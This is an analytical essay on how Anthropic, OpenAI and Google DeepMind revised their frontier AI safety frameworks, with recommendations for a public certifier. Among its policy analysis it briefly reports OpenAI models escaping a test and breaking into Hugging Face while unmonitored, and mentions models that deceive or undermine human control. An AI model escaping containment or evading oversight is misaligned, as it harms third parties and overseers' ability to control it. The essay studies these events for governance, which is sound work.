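In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule, lengthened the three months to six and removed the buffer. It said that frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods, and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it required a written case that a model was far enough from every threshold.

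At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed its old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. It had changed the tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024. But the new version of the policy relaxed both the deadline and the buffer requirement. This could be sensible if the old rules were unworkable, but it could also serve to excuse the company's lapses.

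Version 2.0 changed the thresholds too. Originally, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic made that ability a checkpoint for further testing instead. It explained that it had set the old threshold while still working out the potential threats, and that this level of ability did not need ASL-3 protection. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

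Two smaller revisions came just before Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but the change relaxed the standard just before Anthropic first had to meet it.

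### Four rewordings of one threshold

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other:

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
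| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same doubling, but only if the trend seems likely to accelerate further |

The current text also counts a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost.

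In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithms each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two such periods into the time of one, which gives growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity could speed up progress much less, because twice the input does not guarantee twice the output. In the April revision, Anthropic therefore chose the reading that is harder to reach. On its website, Anthropic describes the change as not significantly altering the policy, while its log mentions "some substantive changes" to match the original intent.

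The July revision covers the case where AI does much of the research but overall progress does not speed up. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall trend is steady and it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. The revision suits this aim but leaves out the danger that people could lose track of research that AI systems mostly do themselves, even if progress stays steady.

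Anthropic made this change on 8 July 2026, a week before the date covered by its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, the public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

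On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to Zinner, who quotes an amended prospectus for the company's share sale, it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on any current model. The policy permits this because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Anthropic made this finding four months after its last rewording, though it could have kept avoiding it, which is evidence against the view that it rewrites thresholds only to escape them. But outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's published work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who promised a report on where the company stands against its policy and defended the redactions by arguing that the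 details could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify as stricter or looser. The 2025 version covered models that could substantially help state programmes. Since May 2026, the threshold has covered models that could replace specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world, for a team with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs. The smaller team makes the threshold easier to reach, but the requirement to replace specialists makes it harder. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' later releases don't raise it. Anthropic made the May change two weeks before it released Mythos 5, and explained only that the new wording matched the danger better.

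### The end of the pledge to pause

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause, whatever other developers did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of competition it expected.

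The rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out the entry-level research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 requires regular risk reports on all deployed models, so on reporting it is stricter than the old policy. The loosening concerns what happens if the risk turns out to be too high:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
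| Strong evidence that all competitors at this level have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor with weak safeguards | No promised delay |

"Highly capable" refers to the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic now expects its models to cross. Anthropic's obligations once a model crosses it depend on what the company knows about its competitors, and it expects to often lack that information. Anthropic has committed to nothing when it is unsure, although it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

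The change has become part of a wider dispute about Anthropic, which thezvi follows in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, lists the abandoned pledge among the reasons to doubt that the company still puts safety first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions that included delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions cost the company a lot but thinks that circumstances forced several of them. Such decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution, but they don't let outsiders predict what it will do next time, which was the purpose of the pledge.

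Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, and that this framework sets no binding rules for models the company uses internally. If California's fines for violating a framework apply only to the compliance document, a company has good reason to keep that document modest and make its ambitious promises elsewhere.

Anthropic has replaced the hard commitments with published goals that it grades itself against. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one that it completed in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for getting past Anthropic's own biological and chemical filters that did at least as well as hundreds of outside participants in its reward programme. The page keeps the original wording, so readers can check whether the goal changed, but Anthropic decides whether it has met the goal.

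### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. The company could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. The April 2025 version reduced the areas to three and kept only the high and critical levels. OpenAI could now release a model rated high with sufficient safeguards. Dropping the lower levels made little practical difference, since they had not blocked any release.

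OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework mattered more. Its models had reached "medium" in that area, and the company said it would deal with the danger through its usage rules instead of a capability threshold. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the evidence of danger alone probably didn't decide either change.

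The 2025 version also introduced a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). The Decoder notes that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Three months after the update, OpenAI first rated a system "High" in biology.

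The second rewrite followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes the argument that the incident might already have crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. But the threshold's wording left room for dispute. One expert pointed out that it requires attacks "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the breach might not have been severe enough.

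On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might be "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since required such monitoring for its most capable training runs. Two weeks after the announcement, it rated Astra "Critical" under the existing threshold, so it did not use the rewrite to avoid the rating.

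OpenAI has described the changes in a series of posts, and no finished replacement for the 2025 framework seems to be public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the new procedures. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. A model must pass one safety review before employees may use it for practical work and another before the public may use it. These rules apply earlier in a model's life than the old ones, but they don't change the level of ability that counts as dangerous.

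InfoCom reports that the capability limits OpenAI proposed in December could be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities develop. OpenAI's leaders presented the company's pause in training as a sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common standards would remove the disadvantage of pausing when others might not. But OpenAI calculates its published perplexity values with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

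### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version added an approach to models that might deceive people and undermine human control. The September version added a threshold for manipulation, a month after the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning score for weapons. Both additions broadened the framework, and neither raised the weapons threshold to keep that model below it.

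The February version also contained a competitor clause, though a vaguer one than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others had to do so or which protocols it might drop.

### Competitor clauses as a peg on safeguards

A frontier-pegged threshold changes the level of ability that counts as too high, while a competitor clause changes how much protection the company requires above that level. Suppose protection is measured on an invented scale from 0 to 100, and a company requires 80 for any model above its threshold. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with protection of 40. Under OpenAI's clause, the company could lower its requirement to 45 if it announced the change and stayed more protective than the competitor. A reader who checked only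 the capability threshold would miss this change.

If several companies have such a clause, the least careful one sets the minimum for all. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively over time. The condition that overall risk must not rise is weaker than it seems, because the increase will look small if the company compares its release with a world that already contains the unprotected model. This happened with each of the three virus-design models as they were released one after another.

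The case for these clauses is better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the least protected model available, so strict safeguards on a second model of the same ability achieve little. Accidents work differently, because every poorly controlled model adds its own chance of disaster. If company A has a 2% chance of losing control of a model in a given year and company B has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them does, assuming the two are independent, is

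1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%

If A relaxes its controls until its own chance is 9%, the combined chance rises to 18.1%. B's carelessness doesn't justify A taking more risk. A competitor clause could reasonably cover filters against misuse, but not the measures that keep a model contained.

The peg to competitors can also raise the level of protection. Under Anthropic's version, if all its competitors have strong safety measures, the company must match them even if that delays its own models. This works only if companies can verify one another's safeguards, which they mostly cannot do yet.

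### Evidence, competition and the cost of complying

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the reasons the companies gave and on what had just happened:

| Revision | Change | Direction | Timing | Company's reason | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Three-month tests become six-monthly, sixfold buffer dropped | Looser | After it missed both rules | Rushed tests were worse, buffer too hard to predict | Cost of complying |
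| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Self-copying no longer triggers ASL-3, AI research threshold added | Mixed | Seven months before Opus 4 | Old threshold was provisional | View of the risk, no data given |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | AI research threshold split, state weapons programmes added | Mostly tighter | Seven weeks before Opus 4 | Clarify what needs more than ASL-3 | View of the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped, competitor clause added | Looser | Three months before first "High" in biology | Others might release without safeguards | Competition, for the clause |
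| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | Eight days before Opus 4 | Theft matters little to the weapons danger | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Manipulation threshold added | Tighter | A month after an early warning on weapons | New kind of severe harm | View of the risk |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to pause replaced | Looser | Two weeks after doubts about Opus 4.6 | Pausing alone could backfire | Competition |
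| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" means pace, not productivity | Reworded, harder to reach | Five weeks after 3.0 | Ambiguous wording | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Model must replace top weapons specialists | Reworded | Two weeks before Mythos 5 | Match the danger better | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress no longer counts | Reworded, harder to reach | A week before the date the risk report covers | Detect runaway acceleration | Unclear |
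| OpenAI, from August 2026 | Monitoring and reviews begin during training | Tighter | A month after the breach | The breach and Astra's results | Evidence of risk |

Only one of these revisions clearly followed published evidence of danger, and it came only after a real attack. In the two cases where the table lists competition as the cause, the companies gave that reason themselves, though the competitive danger may not have been as great as they claimed.

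The unclear cases look suspicious mainly because of their timing, which is weak evidence. If a company releases a major model every two months, a revision on a random day has almost a one in four chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. A company also learns the most about its thresholds while testing a new model, so honest corrections would cluster around releases too. To tell whether a revision was an honest correction, outsiders would need to know what test results the company had when it changed the text. Anthropic's log gives reasons for each change but not those results.

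### What a public certifier can take from this

A certifier can remove most of the suspicion about timing by judging each application by the ceiling in force on the day it was filed, unless new evidence of a hazard requires a stricter one. When it changes a ceiling, it should publish the old and new wording together and state how many pending applications would get a different verdict. A developer can't easily do the same, because it is the only applicant under its own rules.

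Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted thirteen months because the company could not measure it. A certifier has the same problem with the margin for later improvements, so it should test its method for setting that margin on real models before making it binding. Testing every three months is also a problem for certifiers as well as developers, since public laboratories can run short of staff and rush their work too.

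An interval fixed in months also becomes looser when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a six-month interval allows threefold growth between tests. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold a year, the same interval allows ninefold growth, more than the old buffer allowed for. A rule that requires new tests after each fourfold growth in effective compute would shorten the interval automatically, from about seven and a half months to about four. For specialists built on general models, a certifier could tie renewals to measured gains in the underlying models.

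The argument for competitor clauses mostly does not apply to certification. If every company needs a certificate, refusing one applicant does not let a less careful competitor take its market. Authorities in different countries could still face similar pressure, because a foreign authority may certify a model that the domestic one refuses. An international agreement should therefore bar an authority from citing another's leniency as a reason to relax its own ceiling or conditions.

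A certifier also cannot copy Anthropic's finding based on future models. A certificate concerns one existing model, and it would be unfair to refuse it because later models may be dangerous. Forecasts are more useful when officials decide whether to let a training run begin or to review a ceiling early.

Developers know more about their models than a public certifier would, and this is the hardest difference to make up for. A developer sees its unreleased models months before anyone else, so it can rewrite a threshold before outsiders know that a model is approaching it. An authority that trains no models has no product to protect, but it may learn of a new ability only when a developer applies for certification. METR had inside access to Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. A public certifier would need a legal right to the same data,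 including results from models that the developer doesn't plan to release.
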